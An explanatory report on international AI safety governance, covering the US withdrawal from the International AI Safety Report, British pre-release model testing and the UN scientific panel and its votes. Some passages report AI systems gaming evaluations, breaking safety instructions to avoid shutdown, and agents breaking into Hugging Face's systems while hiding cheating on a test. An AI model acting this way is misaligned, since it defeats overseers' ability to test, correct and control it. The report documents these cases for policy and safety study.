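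The administration dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph first reported this on 11 October 2026, and Reuters relayed the news on 12 October in a report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in a speech that his government had worked with Washington to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models.

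Washington gave no public reason for the reversal. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, who himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Reuters saw a softer American stance on international AI safety efforts, but that may overstate the change, because Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" only weeks earlier. The reversal looks more like a favour to an ally, and it only restored an arrangement that had existed in the spring. Narayan was confident that his testers would get the latest models, but he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

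### Why access to models matters

Bengio's team does not test models itself, so its account of what a new model can do is only as good as the tests that others have run and published. Testers need access from the developer to evaluate the most advanced American models, and the kind of access determines what they can learn.

Early access gives defenders time, because testers who have to wait for the release start at the same moment as the attackers. The minister told the Lords that before Mythos came out, the British institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised companies and regulators on how to prepare, mostly by taking basic precautions.

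Access to a version with fewer safeguards helps testers distinguish what a model can do from how well its safeguards work. If Fable 5, the public version, refuses to write an attack on a bank, the refusal shows that the safeguards worked on that attempt, but not whether the model could have written the attack for someone who got past them. Tests of Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, come closer to showing that. A report based only on tests of Fable 5 could make the underlying model look much less capable than it is.

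Testers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also need to see the steps, not just the result. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who researches such evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, which only the full record would reveal.

To measure a trend, an institute needs access to successive models. The British institute's first report on frontier AI trends estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. An institute that misses a model has a gap in its data, and if that model is the strongest one, the institute may underestimate how fast AI is improving.

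Developers could fill these gaps with their own results or hire private evaluators, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to do. But a developer can limit what a private evaluator sees, or stop using it. Government institutes have a weaker version of this problem, because neither the British nor the American one can compel a company to hand over a model. In the Lords debate, one member wanted Parliament to let the British institute delay or prevent the launch of a dangerous model. The minister preferred to leave the risks to each industry's regulators.

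The United States also has more access to Chinese models than China has to American ones. It can examine GLM-5.2 at any time because Z.ai published the model, but no Chinese institute could examine Mythos 5.1 when it came out, and even Britain could not. If the US government told China that American models had become dangerously good at hacking, Chinese officials would have to rely on the word of that government, the developers or whichever outsiders had been allowed to test the models.

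## Why does the 2026 International AI Safety Report lack United States backing, and what did that change?

The second International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 without American backing, as its chair, Bengio, confirmed to the press at the time. The Commerce Department, which had supplied the American panel member for the first edition, did not answer a request for comment, and the Trump administration appears never to have publicly explained its decision. The refusal had little visible effect on the report. American academics still helped write it, OpenAI joined the American companies that reviewed it, and some of its most worrying evidence came from American developers.

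### What the United States withheld

The contributor pages of Bengio's 2025 edition list 30 countries that nominated someone to the advisory panel, and those of the 2026 edition list 29. The United States is the only country that left, and no country joined. This is easy to miss because the 2026 text refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the EU, the UN and the OECD. The abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure of 29 nations.

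Bengio said that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. Governments that sign don't vouch for the findings, so in practice the United States withheld its name and, presumably, any help with promoting the findings at home. A year earlier, the UK government had advertised the first edition as mandated by countries "including France, China and the United States".

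The United States probably decided late not to back the report. The July 2025 list of Bengio's panel members included Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer. The UK government's October interim update and its second update in November both counted 30 countries on the panel. If those counts are right, the United States left between November and early February 2026. But the July list also referred to 30 countries, when Australia and the Philippines had yet to nominate anyone, so the figure may have been the number of countries Britain had invited.

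### Four possible explanations

Bengio's account is the only direct evidence, and it suggests that Washington did make a decision. Someone in the administration commented on the drafts, so at least one office knew the report was coming. Australia and the Philippines appear in the final list, which shows that a government could fill a vacancy after July. Still, it may be that nobody senior considered the question, and that "declined" describes an official who could not get approval in time.

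American officials may have objected to the report's content, which would explain why they read drafts and then refused to back the finished text. This is an inference, because their comments are not public. It also doesn't fully explain why the United States left, since under the UK government's procedures, an administration that disliked one chapter could have stayed and had its nominee's objection noted in the report.

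The second edition was also closer to the administration's stated priorities than the first. Bengio's team had dropped the chapters on bias and the environment, which overlap with the "equity" and "climate" that Kratsios derided in New Delhi. They still covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which Lutnick had told his testing center to study. Officials might still have objected to other chapters, such as the one on losing control of AI, or the one on jobs, given Vance's declaration that AI would never replace people.

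There is much better evidence that the administration disliked the safety framing, notably Vance's speech in Paris and Lutnick's new name for the institute. Either might well have made an official hesitate to put the country's name on an *AI Safety Report*. But this is evidence of a general attitude, and its link to this particular refusal is an inference. Warren was still on the panel list a month after Lutnick renamed the institute, so the word "safety" was not an immediate obstacle.

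The timing best fits a general US withdrawal from international bodies. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, weeks before the report came out. Two days after publication, it opted out of a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Later that month, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

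The pattern has exceptions. China also opted out of the military declaration but kept its nominee on Bengio's panel, and the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration less than three weeks after the Safety Report appeared. Washington was choosing which international texts to join, so the pattern alone can't explain why it didn't back the Safety Report.

The last two explanations together are the most plausible. Officials had no enthusiasm for a report about safety, and by early 2026 the United States needed a positive reason to back any international document. This is a guess based on the administration's other behavior, and a single published memo could disprove it.

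### Who still took part

Bengio chooses the writers, so the government's absence did not prevent American scientists from taking part. The table counts people by the employer listed on the contributor pages. It includes the lead writers but leaves out American think tanks, such as the Carnegie Endowment.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating countries | 30 | 29 |
| Writers at US universities | 12 of 30 | 9 of 33 |
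| Senior advisers at US universities | 9 of 32 | 7 of 24 |
| Large American AI companies among the reviewers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft | The same five and OpenAI |
| Large Chinese AI developers among the reviewers | Zhipu | None |

The share of writers at American universities fell from 40% to 27%, while their share of the senior advisers hardly changed. The narrower scope probably explains part of the fall. Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, who is known for her research on AI's energy use, helped write the first edition, but the second had no chapter on the environment. Some American academics may also have become warier of a project their government had become less supportive of, but there is no evidence of this, and five of the nine writers from American universities who worked on the second edition were new to the team.

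American companies had a larger role in reviewing the second edition than the first, while Chinese companies had a smaller one. The leading American developers reviewed the second edition, but no large Chinese developer did, even though China's government backed the report and the United States government would not. Zhipu, which had reviewed only the first edition, now calls itself Z.ai and makes GLM-5.2, the model that American officials tested in 2026.

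### How far the findings rest on American companies' data

Some of the report's most important evidence exists only because American developers published it. Bengio and colleagues cite "security analyses by AI companies" for their finding that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* gave the example of an attack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool, Claude Code, against 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The company estimated that 80% to 90% of the work needed no human intervention.

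The finding on biological weapons also depends on developers, because it describes what the companies could not rule out in their own tests. Outsiders need the test results to assess how close the judgment was. Some of the evidence on emotional dependence also comes from OpenAI, which estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show a high level of emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*.

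Other findings rely less on a developer's word. In 2025 an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). The report also draws on experiments in which participants mistook AI-generated text for human writing 77% of the time.

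Developers still publish company data for their own reasons, but Washington's refusal removed one possible check on it. The American and Chinese governments both have some cause to distrust Anthropic, for example. Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* notes that the company accuses Chinese state hackers and wants any slowdown in AI to preserve America's lead over China. The Trump administration, meanwhile, put the company on a supply chain blacklist. American government testers have examined Anthropic's models and could have confirmed or corrected parts of its account. An American official on the panel would have been well placed to share their findings, though no rule required panel members to share their governments' results.

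### Did the evidence change, or the people?

The second edition is more alarming than the first about what AI can already do. In January 2025 Bengio had to add a note saying there was no public information about the real-world capabilities of o3, a new OpenAI model with striking test scores. A year later, the second edition reported that AI systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes. The chair's office gave a figure of "multiple hours" in its press release, but that was for tasks the systems had managed to complete, and the office did not claim they could do so reliably.

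The 2026 International AI Safety Report also expresses more concern than before about the tests themselves. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. Yoshua Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

These changes rest mainly on new evidence. A Commerce Department official on the panel could not have changed a competition result or stopped a model from recognising a test. The timing also suggests that new evidence was the main reason. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that rapid developments had forced them to publish an early update in October 2025, when the United States had probably not yet left the panel.

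Turnover was much higher among the writers than among the governments, however. Only 13 of the 33 writers in 2026 had also written for the first edition. New writers can change a report's emphasis even when the evidence stays the same, and the second edition has a new chapter on risks to human autonomy. The omissions were certainly deliberate, and they included the separate chapters on market concentration and on the global divide in AI research. Bengio attributed the narrower focus to "extensive consultation". American officials may have influenced it through their comments on drafts, but the report lost their backing too late for that loss to have caused it.

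### What the experts have not settled

In the first edition, contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In the second, Bengio and colleagues consider three outcomes plausible by 2030: progress could slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems speed up AI research.

The 2026 report also could not determine whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. Some studies suggest that AI helps more with biological weapons than an internet search does, but the report calls for more research. On both questions, missing data is as much a problem as disagreement among experts.

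The report leaves open whether AI progress will stall and whether AI will mostly help defenders, which weakens the case that its content forced Washington to withhold backing. An official who expected both outcomes could have backed the report without contradicting it, but would have found it harder to dismiss the evidence that hackers already use AI.

### A third edition

Bengio's team finished the 2026 edition before Anthropic's Mythos appeared. A third edition could cover that model and its successors, but neither Bengio's team nor the British government appears to have announced one by autumn 2026. The second edition was still reaching new audiences that September, with a launch at Daystar University in Kenya. The UK government (2025) has agreed to run the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report.

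The United States does not seem to have taken a position on a third edition either. In September, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Read literally, that does not include Bengio's report, which has no power to control AI. But according to Mila, Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel's next annual report is due to inform the Global Dialogue in May 2027. If American officials are asked to rejoin the safety report, they will have to decide whether they can separate it from the UN panel, whose members they voted against.

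## How did the United States go from joining a UN consensus to voting against the scientific panel?

The United States let the General Assembly create the UN panel without a vote in August 2025. Six months later it demanded a vote on the panel's 40 members and voted against them. The Trump administration had criticised international work on AI before the panel existed, so this formal reversal mainly reflected American officials objecting more openly.

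### The consensus of August 2025

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August by consensus, meaning that no delegation asked for a vote. A government can join a consensus just by staying silent, which takes less than voting yes. It can also let a text pass and then "dissociate" itself, putting on record that it does not support the text. The United States did this with a different resolution in the same session. According to the UN, the American representative objected to the growing number of international theme days and to the text's reaffirmation of the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development goals.

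There is no sign that the United States distanced itself from the AI resolution in this way. The UN's press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, quotes speakers for the developing countries and the EU about the panel, but no American. Such summaries are unofficial and incomplete, so a brief American statement could have gone unreported.

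American diplomats were at the meeting and were willing to object. They called for a recorded vote on a text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The Assembly approved it by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, and the United States cast the only vote against.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the scientific panel without a vote. Its library record reads "Adopted without vote", but the UN's summary is misleading. The summary opens with the AI resolution, then says the Assembly, "also by a recorded vote", adopted the text on the Commonwealth over American opposition. The word "also" wrongly suggests that the AI resolution went to a vote too. Any account in which the United States stood alone against creating the panel has confused the two resolutions.

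Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* makes the opposite mistake, crediting the United States with sponsoring the resolution together with 123 co-sponsors. The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft, according to the Assembly's records, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. That description fits the American resolution of March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI much better. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later said the March 2024 text had 120 co-sponsors, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

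The United States' silence in August is harder to explain than its later opposition, because the administration already had reasons to ask for a vote on the panel. Its AI Action Plan had come out in July. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes the plan's criticism that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values. The plan also called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

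The American representative criticised the text on the Commonwealth for duplicating other UN work and distracting the UN from peace and security. Six months later, the United States made a similar argument as part of its case against the panel, saying that the UN should return to its core missions.

The resolution may have seemed harmless. It created a panel that could not prescribe policy or examine military AI, and a yearly meeting with no power to bind anyone. CSIS describes the text as a "minimum common denominator" compromise. A lone American vote against it would not have stopped it either. Or diplomats in New York may have handled the negotiations before anyone senior in Washington had decided that the panel was worth opposing. This is a guess, but it would explain why the tone changed so quickly once a White House official came to New York.

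### Kratsios at the Security Council

Kratsios spoke at a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, four weeks after the consensus. Bengio had briefed the Council at the start of the meeting, saying that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years. He drew on the International AI Safety Report to describe three dangers: a few companies or countries could gain too much power, criminals and terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and people could lose control of advanced systems. He wanted governments to plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small".

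Axios (2025) quotes Kratsios rejecting any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". The UN's summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, has "in global governance" instead of "and global governance". That wording would mean Kratsios objected only to central control and might have accepted a looser form of international governance. Axios is probably right, since CSIS also has "and", and Kratsios rejected global governance outright five months later in New Delhi.

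In New York, his list of "ideological fixations" included climate, equity and "so-called 'existential risks'", meaning threats to the survival of humanity. The last of these is much closer to the subject of the Safety Report than the first two, which he would attack again in New Delhi. According to the UN's summary, he called these fixations dangers to progress. Neither that summary nor CSIS records any argument against the evidence that Bengio had just presented.

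This is one of the clearest public examples of an American official discounting a risk that a joint assessment covers, but it applies only to the most extreme risk. Kratsios did not dismiss cyberattacks or biological weapons in the passages the UN published, and he warned that overregulation would make it more likely that someone would use AI "for tyranny and conquest". Like Vance in Paris, he accepted that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

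The UN launched the Global Dialogue the next day, 25 September, without the United States, though American companies took part. CSIS reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about closing the gap in technical capacity between countries, and that Meta encouraged other governments to follow the White House's AI Action Plan. This event was only the launch, although Axios called it the first Global Dialogue. Governments held their first full meeting in July 2026.

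CSIS saw a sharper break here than in Paris, where American officials had declined to sign a text but had not explicitly rejected global governance. It also broke with Trump's first term. In 2019 his administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and in 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Neither was a UN body and neither could bind its members, so this record is evidence that the first Trump administration supported voluntary cooperation, not that it supported regulation by the UN.

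The United States (2025) took the same position on 27 October in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. In its prepared statement, it called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and promised that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. The UN panel has no mandate on military AI, so this was not an objection to the panel itself. But American officials had now rejected UN control of AI for both civilian and military uses, before the Secretary-General had proposed any panel members to the Assembly.

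### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly met to appoint the panel on 12 February 2026. Such a list of experts would normally pass without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each country's choice. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both the panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate.

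The phrase "as currently constituted" could mean that Washington had accepted a panel in principle but objected to the members chosen. That would make the American position more consistent, because the members had not been named in August. But the United States could have raised its complaint about the UN's mandate then, since that complaint did not concern the members.

The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so its vote did not block the appointments. The members' terms began that day and run until 11 February 2029. Guterres called the decision "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Mexico and Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote.

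The United States still took part in other UN appointments. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates how UN bodies are run, and nobody asked for a vote.

Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, a concern that had little to do with the American objection. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about this nominee. He said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. Delegates voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject one name and approve the other 39. Ukraine also joined the EU and a group of other countries in a statement that welcomed the panel. The UN's summary gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention or Paraguay's "no".

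Even the panel's supporters wanted different things from it. Britain urged the members to publish rules for how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. China wanted them to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue". China can therefore support the panel without caring much about its findings on dangerous capabilities.

### Why 72 countries are missing from the count

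The votes and abstentions in February add up to 121, but the UN has 193 members. The published totals leave out delegations that are out of the room or do not press a button to vote or abstain.

Some members also cannot vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the Assembly if its unpaid contributions reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. At the February meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears below that limit.

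Other delegations simply miss the vote. According to a 2025 UN General Assembly voting record, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia had intended to support a text but were missing from the count. Turnout also varies widely between votes, as the table shows. The Second Committee, which handles economic questions, has the same 193 members as the full Assembly.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Not counted |
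|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, full Assembly, August 2025 | 114 | 1 | 19 | 59 |
| Consumer product safety, Second Committee, November 2025 | 171 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Members of the UN panel, full Assembly, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Russian draft on the panel, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

Turnout in February was low, but 59 countries also missed the August vote on the Commonwealth of Independent States, so most of the February absences were probably routine. Some governments may have stayed away to avoid offending Washington, though the totals provide no evidence of this. The 72 absent countries should not be counted as opponents, but it would also be wrong to say that every country except two supported the panel. Of the countries that took a recorded position, 97% voted in favour.

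### Geneva and New York

Helberg, the under secretary of state who rejected a global framework for AI in June 2026, left room for some cooperation at an Atlantic Council event that month, weeks before the Dialogue's first full meeting. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he said the United States was still talking to allies about coordinating responses to certain national security threats, and the administration saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues. So he objected mainly to the institutions, and less to the idea that AI creates dangers governments should discuss.

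When the Dialogue met in Geneva in July, the United States appears to have sent a delegation with no senior official leading it. That was still more than it did at the launch. A government can attend the Dialogue to hear the panel's findings without backing the panel.

The American speeches in New York that September showed no softening. According to the Russian technology site CNews, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there. The Security Council held another session on AI that month and heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. CNews reports that the American representative again firmly opposed global governance of AI and objected to shifting responsibility onto international organisations.

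China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. He argued that opposition to this would help "some major powers" keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. CNews took him to mean the United States, though he did not name it. A year earlier, according to CSIS, a Chinese vice foreign minister had attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers" in the same Council, a clear reference to American export controls. Chinese officials at the UN have combined appeals for cooperation with complaints about American policy, which gives Washington another reason to distrust the appeals.

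The American statements to the Council in 2025 and 2026 are consistent on governance, although circumstances had changed. In September 2026 the administration also announced its own talks with China on AI risks, which shows that it was willing to discuss risks with a rival despite its rejection of the UN.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

In November 2026 the Second Committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution that, according to its title, would support the work of the UN panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying the news agency TASS. The site dates the vote to 24 November, and the UN published its press release the next day.

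EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions in the AI vote, while Russian outlets, including Kommersant, give 42. The UN's figure is the better one to use. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade vote and could have confused the two, but turnout suggests that it did not. With 47 abstentions, 183 countries took part in the AI vote, the same number as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms, compared with 178 if there were 42.

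Many of the 57 countries that opposed the Russian draft in November support the panel, so the vote doesn't measure opposition to the panel itself. Only 2 countries had opposed the panel nine months earlier. The EU, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland all joined the February statement welcoming the panel, then opposed the draft in November.

Their objections were largely about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, argued that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns mainly procedural, and Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected instead that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

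Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed Western arguments as tricks to delay important decisions. He claimed that Western governments objected to the substance, especially provisions on sharing technology with developing countries and on preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. He could be partly right, because countries with leading AI companies would not welcome those provisions. But they would still be opposing parts of a Russian text, not a panel of scientists. Many European governments might also hesitate to let Russia, which is at war with Ukraine, speak for a panel they had helped create.

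Votes in favour are also a poor measure of what governments wanted from the UN process. Mexico supported the draft but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the Dialogue's next meeting, which is a reason to want more from the UN process.

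The February vote is therefore better evidence of where governments stand on the panel, though it was formally about a list of names. In November many allies sided with the United States, but most of them did not share its objection to the panel's existence. The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December 2026, and the outcome was unlikely to be very different because the same countries belong to both bodies.

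## Do the United States' objections to the UN panel hold up?

Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission to the UN, presented the American case against the panel in February 2026. According to AP and the United Nations, she said that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, that authoritarian governments might influence it, and that the UN had chosen its members in a "non-transparent way". She also said that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" a technology that will shape economic and strategic competition.

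The panel had not yet met, so Lovelace could judge only its mandate and its members. It has since published a preliminary report and a brief about one incident, which allow a better test. Her complaint about the selection holds up best. The charge of overreach is wrong about the panel's powers, but the panel's leaders and the UN Secretary-General have since made it more plausible. Little evidence so far supports the fears about authoritarian influence and innovation.

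### What the panel published in 2026

The members had less than five months to write the preliminary report, which came out on 1 July. The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, described the process to the General Assembly in June (automatic transcript in UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members formed seven working groups, on subjects ranging from AI science to child safety, and could read other groups' drafts or attend their meetings. At the end, each member had time to read the whole text before deciding whether to approve it. Members who refused could have recorded their disagreement in the report but could not have blocked publication, and Bengio said that nobody refused.

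Even so, the 40 members did not all agree on every line. In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims only "a broad consensus". Ressa told the Assembly that scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She is probably right about the most serious risks, where cautious members could insist on more evidence, but the same process would also have weakened the most hopeful claims.

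At the launch, Ressa summed up the findings, as quoted in The National: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." On pace, the members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. On power, they estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. On control, they found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and they cite laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

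The report is less one-sided than that summary. The members report that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but that Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. They also describe benefits, such as an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which over 3 million researchers now use.

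The panel's mandate kept military AI out of the report, and the panel did not try to cover every other subject. Bengio told the Assembly that it had dealt only "very briefly" with AI systems that design their own successors, although he thinks the leading companies plan to build such systems.

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It covers an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and agents hid their attempts to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

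In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offer two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious and grave" one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

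The evidence for the simpler reading is strong. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief on failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The agents' concealment also supports the second reading, but one incident can't show how often training produces such behavior, so the panel's members also drew on wider research. Their conclusion that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is sweeping for a text they released in an "advance unedited version".

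### Does the panel exceed the UN's mandate?

Lovelace argued that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the organisation should return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Her best argument concerns what follows the panel's findings, which go to the Global Dialogue, which in turn is meant to lead to consultations among governments. A government that wants no global rules might sensibly object at the assessment stage, before other countries have put effort into the later stages.

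The resolution gives the panel very little power, since its reports must not prescribe policy. The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources". The Assembly may decide whether to continue the arrangement when it reviews the panel in the session that opens in September 2027. One of the seven working groups covers human rights, which Lovelace listed as a core mission.

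Some governments did want the panel to make recommendations. At the June meeting, the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China separately hoped for practical ones. India warned the panel against "policy prescription". Bengio sided with India, saying that the panel makes no recommendations because it would otherwise be "very quickly politicized".

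The July report mostly keeps to that rule. The members make mild suggestions, writing that "proactive investment is needed" to make AI reflect more of the world's languages and cultures, and that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help". Lovelace could object more strongly to their explanation of what makes the panel unique, which starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale". Washington disputes that premise, and research on AI could not settle the disagreement. Ressa similarly told UN News (2026) that AI needs "a multilateral solution" and that the UN is the body that could provide it.

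Guterres, the Secretary-General, has blurred the line between assessing AI and governing it more than the scientists have. Eight days after the vote, he said that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). That is a goal for engineers or regulators, and the resolution does not include it. On the day the September brief came out, Guterres endorsed it and noted a call for countries to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, as dpa-AFX reported.

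An assessment led to talk of a standards body within hours, roughly as Lovelace had feared. But the 22 governments could have issued their declaration without any panel, and the declaration doesn't bind the United States. Lovelace was wrong to treat the panel as a regulator, though she had good reason to expect others to use its work to argue for regulation.

A government with that worry can also try to hold the panel to its mandate, as India did at a meeting in June. The transcript of that meeting lists more than 30 speakers, none from the United States.

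### Authoritarian influence

Lovelace promised that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The idea comes from the passage on Chinese influence in Trump's AI Action Plan, and Lovelace's promise to support "like-minded nations" follows that passage almost word for word. The plan accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also names the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that later helped review the candidates for the panel, among the bodies working on AI governance.

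The plan, however, proposed a different remedy from hers. It called for the State and Commerce departments to use America's position inside such bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence. Voting against the panel's members did not increase American influence over them.

The panel has no authority over AI, so no country has ceded any to it. The real concern is whether a government could distort its findings. The 40 members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each, the maximum allowed. AP identifies the Americans as Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Even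 if both of them and the Russian member followed orders from their governments, they would be three of 40 members and would have no veto.

A small group could have more influence over what the panel leaves out, because members who aim for consensus may drop a sentence to avoid conflict. The executive summary of the July report does not use the word "surveillance", the danger Lovelace named. It does warn that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", a warning Beijing is unlikely to have dictated.

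The treatment of open models is a better test, because China had stated a preference. Its representative told the panel in June to encourage the open-sourcing of AI technology. The panel wrote that models anyone can download let countries keep sensitive data at home, but that their developers have "almost none" of the ability to prevent misuse. It said the resulting gap in safety was important to address. China therefore got a mixed answer on open models, and Bengio had already turned down China's request for recommendations. The panel did give plenty of attention to the gap between rich and poor countries, as China had asked, but India, Brazil and dozens of other countries had asked for the same thing.

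Ukraine made a more specific complaint about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, and his reported role at a state-owned bank. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures. It does require voluntary donations to the panel to be public. Ressa told the Assembly that members tell each other when they have concerns about undue influence, and that they strictly limit who can attend meetings or see documents. These precautions are sensible, but they don't help an outsider decide whether Ukraine was right about Neznamov.

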